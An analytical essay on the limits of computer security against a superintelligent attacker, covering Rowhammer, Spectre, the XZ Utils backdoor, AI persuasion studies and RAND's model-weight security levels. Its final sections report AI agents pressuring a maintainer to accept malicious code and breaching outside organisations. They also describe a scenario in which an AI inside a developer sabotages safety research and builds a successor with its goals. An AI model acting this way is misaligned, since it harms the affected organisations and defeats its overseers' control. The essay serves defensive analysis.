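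DDR5, the current generation of memory, has improved circuits for blocking Rowhammer. In September 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google defeated them with an attack named Phoenix. According to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, Phoenix worked on 15 memory devices from SK Hynix, the largest manufacturer, and gave the attacker full control of a computer in under two minutes.

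Rowhammer also works on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Researchers first showed this in 2025, and in 2026 three teams developed more powerful attacks. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports that one attack flipped an average of 129 bits per memory bank, 64 times as many as an attack from the year before. Bit flips on the graphics card then gave access to all of the main computer's memory. Nvidia had advised owners to switch on error correction, which Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, says reduces speed by about 10%. Amir (2026) reports in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that in September GPUThor, another attack on Nvidia's workstation cards, showed that error correction does not solve the problem.

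A more thorough fix, per-row activation counting (PRAC), is on the way. It counts how often the computer opens each row, whereas older circuits tracked only a few rows. If no bit can flip until a row has been opened a known number of times, refreshing the neighbouring rows before then prevents the attack, whatever pattern the attacker uses. PRAC needs extra counter bits in each row of the chip (*PVAC*, 2026). Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes PRAC as reliable, but says that current DDR5 systems don't support it.

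Even PRAC depends on a model of how memory fails. In 2023 Mutlu's group described RowPress, in which a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open for a long time, so counting openings alone would miss it. Pauses for extra refreshes can also reveal what other programs are doing. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) cites two papers from 2025 on side channels that Rowhammer defences create.

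Sims notes that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack outside research. Criminals have easier methods, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of what an attacker would do once software flaws became rare.

### Attacks that nobody has imagined

These cases are the best available evidence for the strongest long-run argument on the attacker's side. Defenders can only prove a system secure against a model of what an attacker might do. A superintelligence will find kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, so every such model will be incomplete. Demski made this argument briefly in a comment beneath Kokotajlo's repost.

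Yudkowsky gives a fuller version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he imagines showing medieval people the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine uses laws of nature that they don't know. In the same way, defenders might watch everything a superintelligence does without recognising the attack. In earlier writing on "security mindset", he argues that blocking each attack you can think of is only ordinary paranoia, and that a careful designer tries to make security depend on as few assumptions as possible.

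Spectre shows that a widely shared assumption can be false for a long time. Processors had used speculative execution since the 1990s, and thousands of engineers understood it. The formula for a program with a hundred flaws uses *d* for the chance that the defender fixes a flaw first. For Spectre, *d* was zero on practically every fast computer in the world.

Defenders may not have the information they need to build a complete model. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reported an attack on AMD processors that uses an undocumented control bit. The attack lets someone who controls a cloud server run code inside a customer's protected virtual machine. The customer could have proved all their own software correct without knowing the bit existed.

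But researchers could have imagined both Spectre and Rowhammer in advance. They had published cache-timing attacks by 2005 and attacks on branch prediction by 2007. *Your processor leaks information – and there's nothing you can do about it*, co-written by Gernot Heiser, one of the designers of seL4, appeared before Spectre became public. Google's researchers and Kocher's group independently combined known techniques to find Spectre at about the same time. A capable AI on the defenders' side could look for such combinations before a design goes to the factory.

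This history also weakens the comparison with the air conditioner. Medieval people didn't know the physics of cooling, whereas engineers know the laws that govern a memory chip but can't work out all the consequences. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) finds that models of the cells still don't fully explain the bit flips that researchers observe. A superintelligence that could work out more of the consequences would have a real advantage without discovering any new physics.

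### What Mozilla's prediction covers

Mozilla expects no such surprises in software like Firefox, because people designed it in parts they could reason about. Spectre doesn't refute this, since the flaw was in processors, but it still affects Firefox's users. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) cites one attack that could read arbitrary memory from within Firefox and another that stole login tokens from web applications running in it.

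VUSec also examined Firefox's JavaScript engine for Branch Target Reuse. According to Phoronix, Mozilla considered clearing the processor's predictions but gave priority to site isolation, which keeps different websites in separate processes. This is a sensible choice, because clearing predictions slows the machine and isolation leaves fewer secrets within an attacker's reach. But isolation relies on the processor to keep those processes apart.

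Mozilla's reasoning also applies poorly to processors. Kocher and colleagues blamed Spectre on decades of layered optimisation, and wrote that nobody could know whether a piece of code was safe across the processors of the time, let alone future ones. Mozilla could be right that Firefox will run out of flaws, while new ones keep appearing in the chips it runs on.

### How much a distant attacker can reach

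An optimist can answer that even the cleverest attacker needs a physical path to the target. Information can't leave a machine without a signal, and a distant attacker can't flip a bit without causing some physical disturbance to it. Kocher and colleagues thought Spectre was mainly dangerous when the attacker could run code on the victim's own processor, though they thought network attacks were conceivable. StackWarp requires the attacker to control the server itself.

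This is a real limit, but researchers have repeatedly found attacks that reach further than designers expected. Rowhammer seemed to need a program running on the victim's machine, but *RowHammer and Beyond* (Mutlu, 2019) lists the remote takeover of a server among the attacks others had demonstrated.

Hertzbleed, from 2022, is a more worrying example. Attackers had long been able to learn secrets from a chip's power use, but they usually needed measuring equipment near the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Researchers Spot New Hertzbleed Flaw Affecting AMD and Intel CPUs* explains that modern processors change their speed according to the data they are processing. Differences in power use therefore cause differences in running time, which an attacker can measure over a network. The researchers extracted a full encryption key from code written to be "constant time", meaning its running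 time shouldn't depend on the secret. Turning off the processor's speed boost usually prevents the attack, but it greatly slows most systems.

Physical noise helps defenders more when they also limit how much an attacker can measure. Timing attacks often need many measurements to separate the signal from the noise. An attack that needs a million measurements would take almost two years on a machine that answers one request a minute. A drug pump could work within that limit, but a busy website couldn't.

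### Simpler chips and proofs about time

A processor that never executes instructions speculatively isn't vulnerable to Spectre. It is slow because it has to wait for memory, but the small critical programs that Buterin calls the secure core often don't need speed. A drug pump's dose limiter, for instance, does very little arithmetic. Rowhammer needs a separate remedy, such as static memory, which takes up more space on a chip but doesn't store bits as electric charge that leaks away.

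Simplicity has to extend to how the processor runs instructions. RISC-V is a fairly simple instruction set that any company can use for its own chips, and some people expected it to avoid Spectre. But in 2026, researchers found that all the major variants of Spectre worked on the commercial RISC-V chips they tested, which reorder and guess at instructions to gain speed. SC Media reports that defences built for other processors don't transfer directly. Switching to new chips could therefore lose years of accumulated protection.

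For faster machines, researchers are extending formal verification to cover timing. A specification might require two runs that differ only in a secret to look the same to anyone who can measure their timing, even while the processor follows a wrong guess. The program with 100 entries would fail this test, because a different password would leave different data in the cache. *SoK* (2021) sets out foundations for such proofs. *SpecIBT* (2026) presents a formally verified protection against Spectre, and *SCHERI* (2026) presents one for CHERI, a processor design that checks in hardware which memory each part of a program may use.

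These proofs need a precise account of what the chip can reveal. In 2018, Kocher and his colleagues asked manufacturers to supply one. If the account leaves out changes in processor speed, code can be proved secure and still be vulnerable to Hertzbleed. Engineers can at least test each new chip against a written account. *SpecIBT* says that many current defences fail because of implementation mistakes or unclear and overly optimistic assumptions, and a proof can expose both.

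### Looking inside a chip

A defender also has to know that the chip in the machine is the one its designers intended. The hardware designer Andrew Huang proposed checking this with IRIS ("Infra-Red, In Situ"). Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so with suitable packaging an owner can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip without removing it from its board. The pictures are too coarse to show individual modern transistors, but they can show whether the larger blocks match the design, and so could reveal a substantial hidden circuit.

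This would help against a tampered chip, but not against Spectre or Rowhammer, which work on chips built as their manufacturers designed them. Owners need both a trustworthy design and a way to check that their chips match it.

### Disconnected machines and one-way links

Defenders can also *air-gap* a computer, which means disconnecting it from every network so that an outsider can't send it anything directly. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have spent more than a decade showing that such machines can still leak data. In their experiments, hostile software already on the computer encodes data in heat, fan noise or radio waves, and a nearby receiver picks it up. The rates below are roughly the best they reported for each method, and the last two columns are calculated by division.

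| Method | Range | Rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 40 centimetres | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| Fan noise | A few metres | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Radio waves from memory | A few metres | 1,000 bits a second | A quarter of a second | 250 years |

So isolation protects a large database much better than it protects a key. But the attacker first has to get software onto the isolated machine, perhaps through an update or an employee. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010, probably got in on USB sticks. It didn't need a fast connection back to its makers because it carried its own instructions. A superintelligence could presumably write software that needed even less help, so low data rates are a much better defence against theft than against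 sabotage.

A *data diode* is a less drastic measure. It is a fibre link with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so data can travel in only one direction whatever the software does. A power station can use one to send readings to engineers elsewhere without accepting any commands back. The engineers then can't adjust or update the station remotely, so somebody has to bring each fix in by hand. That may be worthwhile for a station that rarely changes, but a hospital couldn't isolate its patient records this way because its staff have to read and change them all day.

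### How long replacement would take

Security updates can change some of a processor's behaviour, but they can't add PRAC's counters to a memory chip. Rowhammer suggests that hardware improves slowly. Mutlu points out that two major memory makers published papers on their solutions only in 2023, nine years after his group's study. In 2025, PRAC was an approved standard but was still absent from the machines people were using.

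Old equipment then has to wear out. As a rough illustration, if a better chip takes four years to design and manufacture in quantity, and servers last six years, data centres would finish replacing theirs after about ten. Replacing hospital scanners that last 15 years would take until year 19, and industrial controllers that last 25 years until year 29. Governments could pay owners to replace equipment sooner, and AI might shorten the design work, but technicians would still have to install and test the new machines.

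But defenders could start by replacing the controllers of pumps, valves and circuit breakers, which can run on small, slow chips that older factories can make. Within perhaps a decade, that would protect many of the machines that lives depend on, if their owners knew which machines those were.

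## The XZ Utils backdoor and attacks through people

Proofs and better chips don't help much if the attacker is one of the people who write the software. In 2024 somebody nearly put a *backdoor*, a hidden way around a system's login checks, into a large share of the world's Linux servers. The attacker had volunteered to help with XZ Utils, and nobody reviewing the code noticed the backdoor.

### How Jia Tan took over a library

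XZ Utils is free software for compressing data. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system, used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone, and was as overstretched as many of the volunteers who now receive Glasswing's reports. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) gives the main events:

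- **October 2021.** Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement. More useful ones followed.
- **April to June 2022.** Two other strangers, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems, that this was "an unpaid hobby project", and that Tan might take a bigger role.
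- **December 2022.** Tan was by now changing the project's code directly.
- **2023.** Tan published a first release and had Google's automatic testing service send its bug reports to Tan. A newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed a small speed improvement, which later gave the backdoor a place to attach itself.
- **February 2024.** Tan hid the backdoor in two files that looked like test data, and released version 5.6.0.

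Kumar and Ens were probably inventions of the attacker, since their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet.

The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified it to report to systemd, the program that starts other services, and systemd's library loaded XZ's library. This brought Tan's code into OpenSSH's memory, where it replaced the function that checks signatures. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

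Tan added the script that activated the backdoor only to the release archive, which Linux distributions use to build their own copies, and not to the project's public source code. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, note that such archives normally differ a little from the public source, so an extra file didn't look suspicious.

### How much was luck

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor on 28 March, 33 days after the release. In *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024), he explained that he was doing small speed tests and wanted little else running on the computer when he saw that failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time. He said he hadn't noticed slow logins, although people often say he did. He then remembered an odd error from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He wrote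 that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences".

Freund (2024) reported in his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it. The backdoored versions had mostly reached pre-release systems, including Debian's testing version and the trial version of Fedora 40. But the backdoor could have reached ordinary servers within months, because Tan and Jansen were pressing distributions to adopt the latest version. Tan asked Ubuntu to do so on the day Freund found the backdoor.

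The memory-checker errors might have led somebody else to the backdoor, since people at Red Hat had seen them too. But Tan had removed their cause in version 5.6.1 and given a misleading explanation for the change. The remaining clue was the delay, which came from a slow search through function names in memory. A better programmer could probably have shortened it.

LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* also gives the free-software community some credit. Freund could find out why a program was slow because its code and the tools for examining it were open to him. This openness helps defenders, but only if the attacker leaves something odd to investigate. We also hear mainly about the backdoors that failed, so we can infer little from one lucky discovery about how many others exist.

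### Why finding accidental flaws is not enough

Mozilla's search for flaws relied on a tool that reports when a program misuses memory. A well-made backdoor need not misuse memory, because it works as its author intended. Random inputs wouldn't have revealed what XZ's backdoor did either, because it obeyed only commands signed with a secret key, and a random input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature.

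In the model of a program with a hundred flaws, the attacker has to find a flaw before the defender fixes it. An attacker who plants a flaw already knows where it is and has made it hard for others to find. The defender could therefore fix all hundred original flaws and still be breached through the planted one.

Fixing accidental flaws may make planted ones more common. LWN suggests, though it admits this may be wishful thinking, that skilled attackers used to find enough ordinary flaws and that better security is now pushing some of them to attempt backdoors, which are slow and risky. Healey sees a similar shift after the internet worms of the early 2000s. The worms needed almost no deception because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Microsoft then stopped developing new Windows features for two months while it retrained its staff in security. Deception mattered more as flaws became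 scarcer, although Healey also attributes the change to better network defences and the arrival of professional criminals and spies. He thinks deception may become prominent again once AI has found and patched the vulnerabilities.

Some defences work against both accidental and planted flaws. If the compression library had run in its own compartment, as the camera software did on the Little Bird helicopter, it could have damaged the files it handled but not the login program. A proof that only authorised users can log in would also rule out planted flaws, as long as it covered all the code loaded into the login program's memory.

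A planted flaw can also look like an honest mistake. Four days after the first bad release, Tan added a typo to a test that checks whether a computer has Landlock, a Linux sandbox. The typo made the test always fail, so XZ behaved as if no computer had it. A careful AI reviewer might catch such an error, but the attacker could apologise, correct it and try again.

### A backdoor that is in no source code

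Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that no amount of reading source code would reveal. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) he explained how to hide it in a compiler:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles Unix's login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both of these changes.
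3. Compile this compiler, then delete both changes from its source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the compiler that people run still contains the trick and passes it on to every later version.

David A. Wheeler published an answer in 2005, which he called diverse double-compiling. To check a suspect compiler, the defender needs its source code and a second compiler from an unrelated team:

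1. Compile the suspect's source code with the second compiler. The new compiler should behave exactly as the suspect's source says, although its own machine code will look different.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the suspect's source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect, bit by bit.

If the suspect is honest, it and the new compiler follow the same instructions, so they should produce identical output from the same source. If the suspect contains Thompson's trick, the result won't match. (The method assumes that the suspect was originally made by compiling its own source, and that compiling the same code twice gives the same bits.)

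The second compiler can be slow and full of bugs, as long as it translates this one program correctly and doesn't contain a matching trick. A defender can repeat the test with several compilers, including some written decades before any superintelligence existed, and an attacker would have to corrupt every one. But Thompson warned that the same trick works at lower levels, such as a processor's microcode. Wheeler's test also can't detect a backdoor that is present in the source code.

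Reproducible builds apply the same idea to ordinary programs. Two people who build a program from the same source normally get slightly different files, because the build time or folder names end up in the result. If the developers remove these differences, strangers can build the program on separate machines and compare digital fingerprints of the results. A mismatch means that somebody may have tampered with one of the machines.

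This wouldn't have caught Tan by itself, because everyone who built XZ from the release archive would have got the same backdoor and the fingerprints would have matched. Building straight from the public source would have left out the activating script, and Arch Linux switched to doing so on the day of the discovery. Tan could have put the script in the public source too, but that is where people were most likely to read it.

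### A thousand Jia Tans

The campaign against XZ lasted two years and five months. In LWN's view, it took considerable resources, quite possibly those of a state, and an attacker willing to wait that long has a good chance of gaining trust in many important projects. Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could soon make such attacks much simpler.

A superintelligent attacker could run a thousand of these campaigns at once. If each independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Even if each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. Real campaigns aren't independent, because after one is discovered, maintainers search for others like it. An attacker would therefore want its false volunteers to have as little in common as possible.

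Investigators became suspicious of Kumar and Ens partly because their email addresses had never appeared in a data breach, as most people's eventually do. An AI could give each invented person a more convincing history, with years of ordinary posts. Projects could insist on meeting their maintainers in person, but they would lose honest volunteers, and a human accomplice could attend in the AI's place.

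An AI agent has already made a crude attempt at this kind of attack. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent in one of its tests had tried and failed to pressure a real open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code.

An AI that people already use to write software could skip the work of gaining their trust. Jia Tan spent more than a year earning permission to change XZ's code, but a company may let its coding assistant change the company's code from the first day.

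### How persuasive AI already is

Kumar's and Ens's emails were blunt, and they worked on a man who was already tired. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, compares today's AI with people who persuade for a living. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who voted on the topics, were each paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win £1,000. The table shows how many points opinion shifted relative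 to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

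Slowing the AI down did close the gap. It normally answered within a second with about 290 words, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

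In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. This decline would matter a lot in an election campaign, but less to an attacker who only needs to persuade someone for long enough to get one approval.

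The people in the study were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they risked at most a pound. Changing someone's opinion of a policy is very different from getting an engineer to break a rule, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test. No persuader in the experiments had a working relationship with the person they were trying to persuade, as Tan had with Collin. So we can't infer from these results how often a superintelligence could talk its way into a power station. But they make it hard to believe that the best human persuaders have reached the limit of persuasion, since AI far short of superintelligence already outperforms them in this setting.

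### What would have stopped Tan

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes the XZ attack as a series of stages and surveys possible countermeasures. The obvious one is to require several people to approve new code, since Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anybody's agreement, according to The Intercept (2024). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several parties review each component, and that a public log record every signature so that nobody can release a version in secret.

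If three reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of being fooled, all three will be fooled less than 1% of the time. But reviewers who hear the same clever argument may all fall for it, and an attacker with enough false identities can supply some of the reviewers. The XZ case isn't encouraging, because Collin himself accepted Jansen's patches, and the project's records suggest that he also let the Landlock typo through. Many projects have no second reviewer.

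Hardware keys solve a narrower problem very well, the theft of logins through fake websites. Each key contains a secret that never leaves the device, and it ties each login to the real website's address. However persuasive a phishing message is, the owner can't give away the secret because the owner doesn't know it. A hardware key would have stopped the intruder who copied the hospital administrator's password, but not one who took over a session after the administrator had logged in. It would not have stopped Tan, who used Tan's own account. Nor does a key protect an account if an attacker can talk the help desk into registering a replacement.

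AI review of every change looks more promising against someone like Tan. A reviewer whose attention never lapses could have flagged that no test used the new test files, or that the release archive contained a script missing from the public source. But an attacker with a copy of the reviewer can keep rewriting a backdoor until it passes. Projects can make this harder by using several different models and keeping some private. They can also review old changes again whenever a better model becomes available. A planted flaw stays in the public record under the account that added it, so it has to pass these later reviews too.

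One LWN reader recommended the approach of intelligence agencies, which assume they will sometimes trust the wrong person and limit what any one person can betray. Another reader applied this to XZ, where a script extracted the backdoor from test files during the build. The script couldn't have done this if the build machine had been unable to read those files. A third pointed out that agencies need a great deal of staff and deliberate inefficiency to maintain such separation, which a hobby project can't manage.

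### When the deceived person is in charge

Tan had to deceive a volunteer about who Tan was, but a superintelligent attacker might instead persuade someone who has the authority to approve what it wants. Suppose an AI convinces the hospital's director to let a new supplier, which the AI controls, run all the hospital's computers. The director's hardware key then correctly proves that the order is genuine. An AI reviewer may find nothing wrong either, because the software does openly what the contract allows. Reproducible builds still confirm that the hospital got the program it ordered, but they can't confirm that it ordered the right one.

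A personal AI adviser might warn the director. Buterin hopes for such advisers because one of his three preconditions is that the attacker doesn't control the world's information. The persuasion study gives some reason to want them, since an adviser could check claims that its user can't judge. But the user has to choose the right adviser and listen to it, and a director who already trusts the hostile AI will probably use it as the adviser. When Kokotajlo objected that nobody in AI 2027 learns how to make an AI loyal, his colleague Eli Lifland replied that learning to tell whether an AI is loyal seemed more important. Lifland thought the hostile AI would have to stop people from discovering such a test, which might be hard if it were only somewhat better than humans.

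Requiring approval from several people can still work, as long as the others can refuse and the director can't dismiss them or change the rule. The number of votes required also matters. In AI 2027, a joint committee voted 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so a two-thirds rule would have blocked the decision. But the AI would then have needed to win over only one more member, and members who all get their information from the same AI are a weak check on each other.

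The most reliable protections are those that nobody in the building can remove quickly. A drug pump with a fixed maximum dose, or a backup that no account can delete for 90 days, protects patients even from a director who sincerely wants to switch it off. However, the director can't switch it off in a real emergency either. When somebody must be free to make a decision, an organisation can at least require a delay so that others have time to object. But Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would keep an AI's persuasive effects from fading, so a week's delay may achieve little if the director spends it talking to the same AI.

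## Security levels for AI developers and the best-defended target

Hospitals and volunteer maintainers are short of money and staff, so their failures are weak evidence of what a rich defender could achieve. AI developers are a better test. They have plenty of money and a strong reason to protect one asset, a model's *weights*, the stored numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to explain how a developer could prevent such a theft.

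### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. The figures below are upper limits for a single operation. They come from RAND's original definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
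|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

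RAND put disgruntled employees and crime syndicates in the same class of attacker because stopping either takes about the same investment. The employee has far less money but starts with access to the company's systems. Specialists in the top class have skills years ahead of public knowledge, can tap communications networks, and can use access that their state has built up over decades.

According to RAND, a system at any of the first four security levels can "likely" stop its attackers. For SL5, the top level, RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most of its attackers.

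### Thirty-eight ways to steal a file

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories, and found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Only four are in the category of running unauthorised code, which includes zero-days. Software flaws help with some of the others, such as attacks on access control systems. But a developer with flawless software would still have to worry about bribery, extortion, wiretaps, hidden devices, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins.

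Eight of the routes are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals could easily overlook them.

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but not about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Public evidence can't settle this, because officials told RAND that the vast majority of such operations they knew of had never become public. The higher security levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

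### What the highest level demands

SL5 includes everything the lower levels require and adds much more:

- The weights stay on a completely isolated network, except when the company uses them to serve customers.
- Everyone who enters the secure area has a supervisor, and guards regularly inspect the equipment.
- Engineers formally verify key hardware and use noise and delays to hide side channels.
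- The company develops its own software and hardware or gets them from extremely reliable suppliers.
- An attacker has to get through eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4.
- Security comes before availability, so engineers can't connect an outside device even to fix a critical fault.

If an attacker has an even chance of passing each layer and the layers are independent, two layers let through one attempt in four and eight let through one in 256. The layers may not be independent if one AI wrote the code for all eight, because that AI, if hostile, could have put a backdoor in each.

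In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It expected some of the work to take years and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

### What has changed since 2024

Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the leading models and defend them against a state's top-priority operation. He estimated that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars to build. He doubted that companies would build them on their own, because others would bear most of the harm from a breach and a company that spent heavily on security would fall behind its competitors.

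In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with engineers from the leading AI companies, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", parts of an isolated network that run only approved and signed code. A physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave would slow a thief who had beaten every other defence. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks.

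The draft leaves some large problems open. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. Commercial AI chips also lack some of the protections the design needs, and chipmakers take years to add such features.

RAND has since become more optimistic about a narrower task. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, and claims that builders could start now with proven technology. The facilities would operate under severe restrictions, with few connections, one-way data links and fixed software. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, and advises starting with detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim has not yet been tested by a real attack.

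Fixed software is much better suited to running a finished model than to researching the next one, but Thiergart and colleagues' main use case is a company whose AI has nearly automated AI research. They note that OpenAI expects to develop automated researchers by 2028, so such an AI could exist before the security is ready.

### Where developers stand

Developers publish few details, and most outside assessments are unfavourable:

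- **May 2025.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged that AI projects fell "far short of state-proof security". In *Security*, a talk from the same month, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND rules that out from SL2 upwards.
- **Mid-2025.** Nevo reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.
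- **December 2025.** *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy, which covered criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state hacking. That is roughly SL3. Anthropic expected to need protection against theft by states later.

As of that December, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, since a careful state would try to keep its theft secret. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

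Governments have begun to work on common rules. In 2026 the American standards institute NIST published a draft on AI data centre security, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for NIST's July workshop lists sessions on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

### Why weights are easier to guard than a hospital

A leading model's weights fill terabytes. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise or dictate them, and such a large file is hard to smuggle out. The company can keep track of where the copies are. Staff and customers mostly need the model's answers, so very few people need to read the file itself.

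Limiting the rate of outgoing data can make a large file slow to steal. At 10 kilobytes a second, roughly 1,700 words of text, a thief would need over three years to copy one terabyte. But a service that sends five words a second to each of a million customers needs about 30 megabytes a second, and a limit that high would let a thief copy the same file in about nine hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

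Some of an AI company's assets are harder to protect than its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied one such asset, the methods used to build models. An employee could explain some of these methods in a short conversation. Their measures for the highest security level include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. A thief who learns a method still needs the computers, data and engineers to use it, but can apply it to several generations of models.

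A hospital has little of this natural protection. Thousands of its employees work with patient records, and limits on outgoing data don't stop sabotage. It also can't put security ahead of availability, because patients need its systems to work.

Critical infrastructure gets more government attention than most hospitals do, but RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt it. So even if an AI company reached SL5, we couldn't expect ordinary institutions to do the same.

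Some critical equipment may be easier to guard than model weights, though. A drug pump's dose limiter doesn't have to process requests from large numbers of strangers, so society could perhaps secure a few thousand such devices to a very high standard without defending every office computer equally well.

### When the attacker is a superintelligence

RAND's levels are based on attacks by human organisations. Most hospitals can ignore the top class of attack because even powerful states can carry out only a handful of such operations. A superintelligent attacker would have far more labour. In AI 2027, Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, or 15 million years of human work per year. If a top-priority operation takes 1,000 people three years, Agent-4 could supply the labour for 5,000 of them a year. It would lack a state's spies and wiretaps, at least at first, but it could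 put as much work into each of thousands of ordinary targets as states put into each of their few top priorities.

The attacker might also start inside the developer's company, as Agent-4 does at OpenBrain. It would then have legitimate network access and colleagues who expect to hear from it, and it might write much of the company's code. Nevo reported in 2025 that Google and Microsoft already attributed up to 30% of their code to AI.

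Real developers' agents have already reached outside systems from this position. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that on 20 July 2026 the company found that its own agents had probably carried out the 11–13 July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents took part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

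RAND's top attackers can plant or recruit insiders too, but a spy has to get through vetting and then usually sees only part of the company. An AI that does most of the research could be present in nearly every team. It could also do harm without stealing its own weights, by sabotaging safety research, weakening the security tools it writes or, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, designing a successor that shares its goals.

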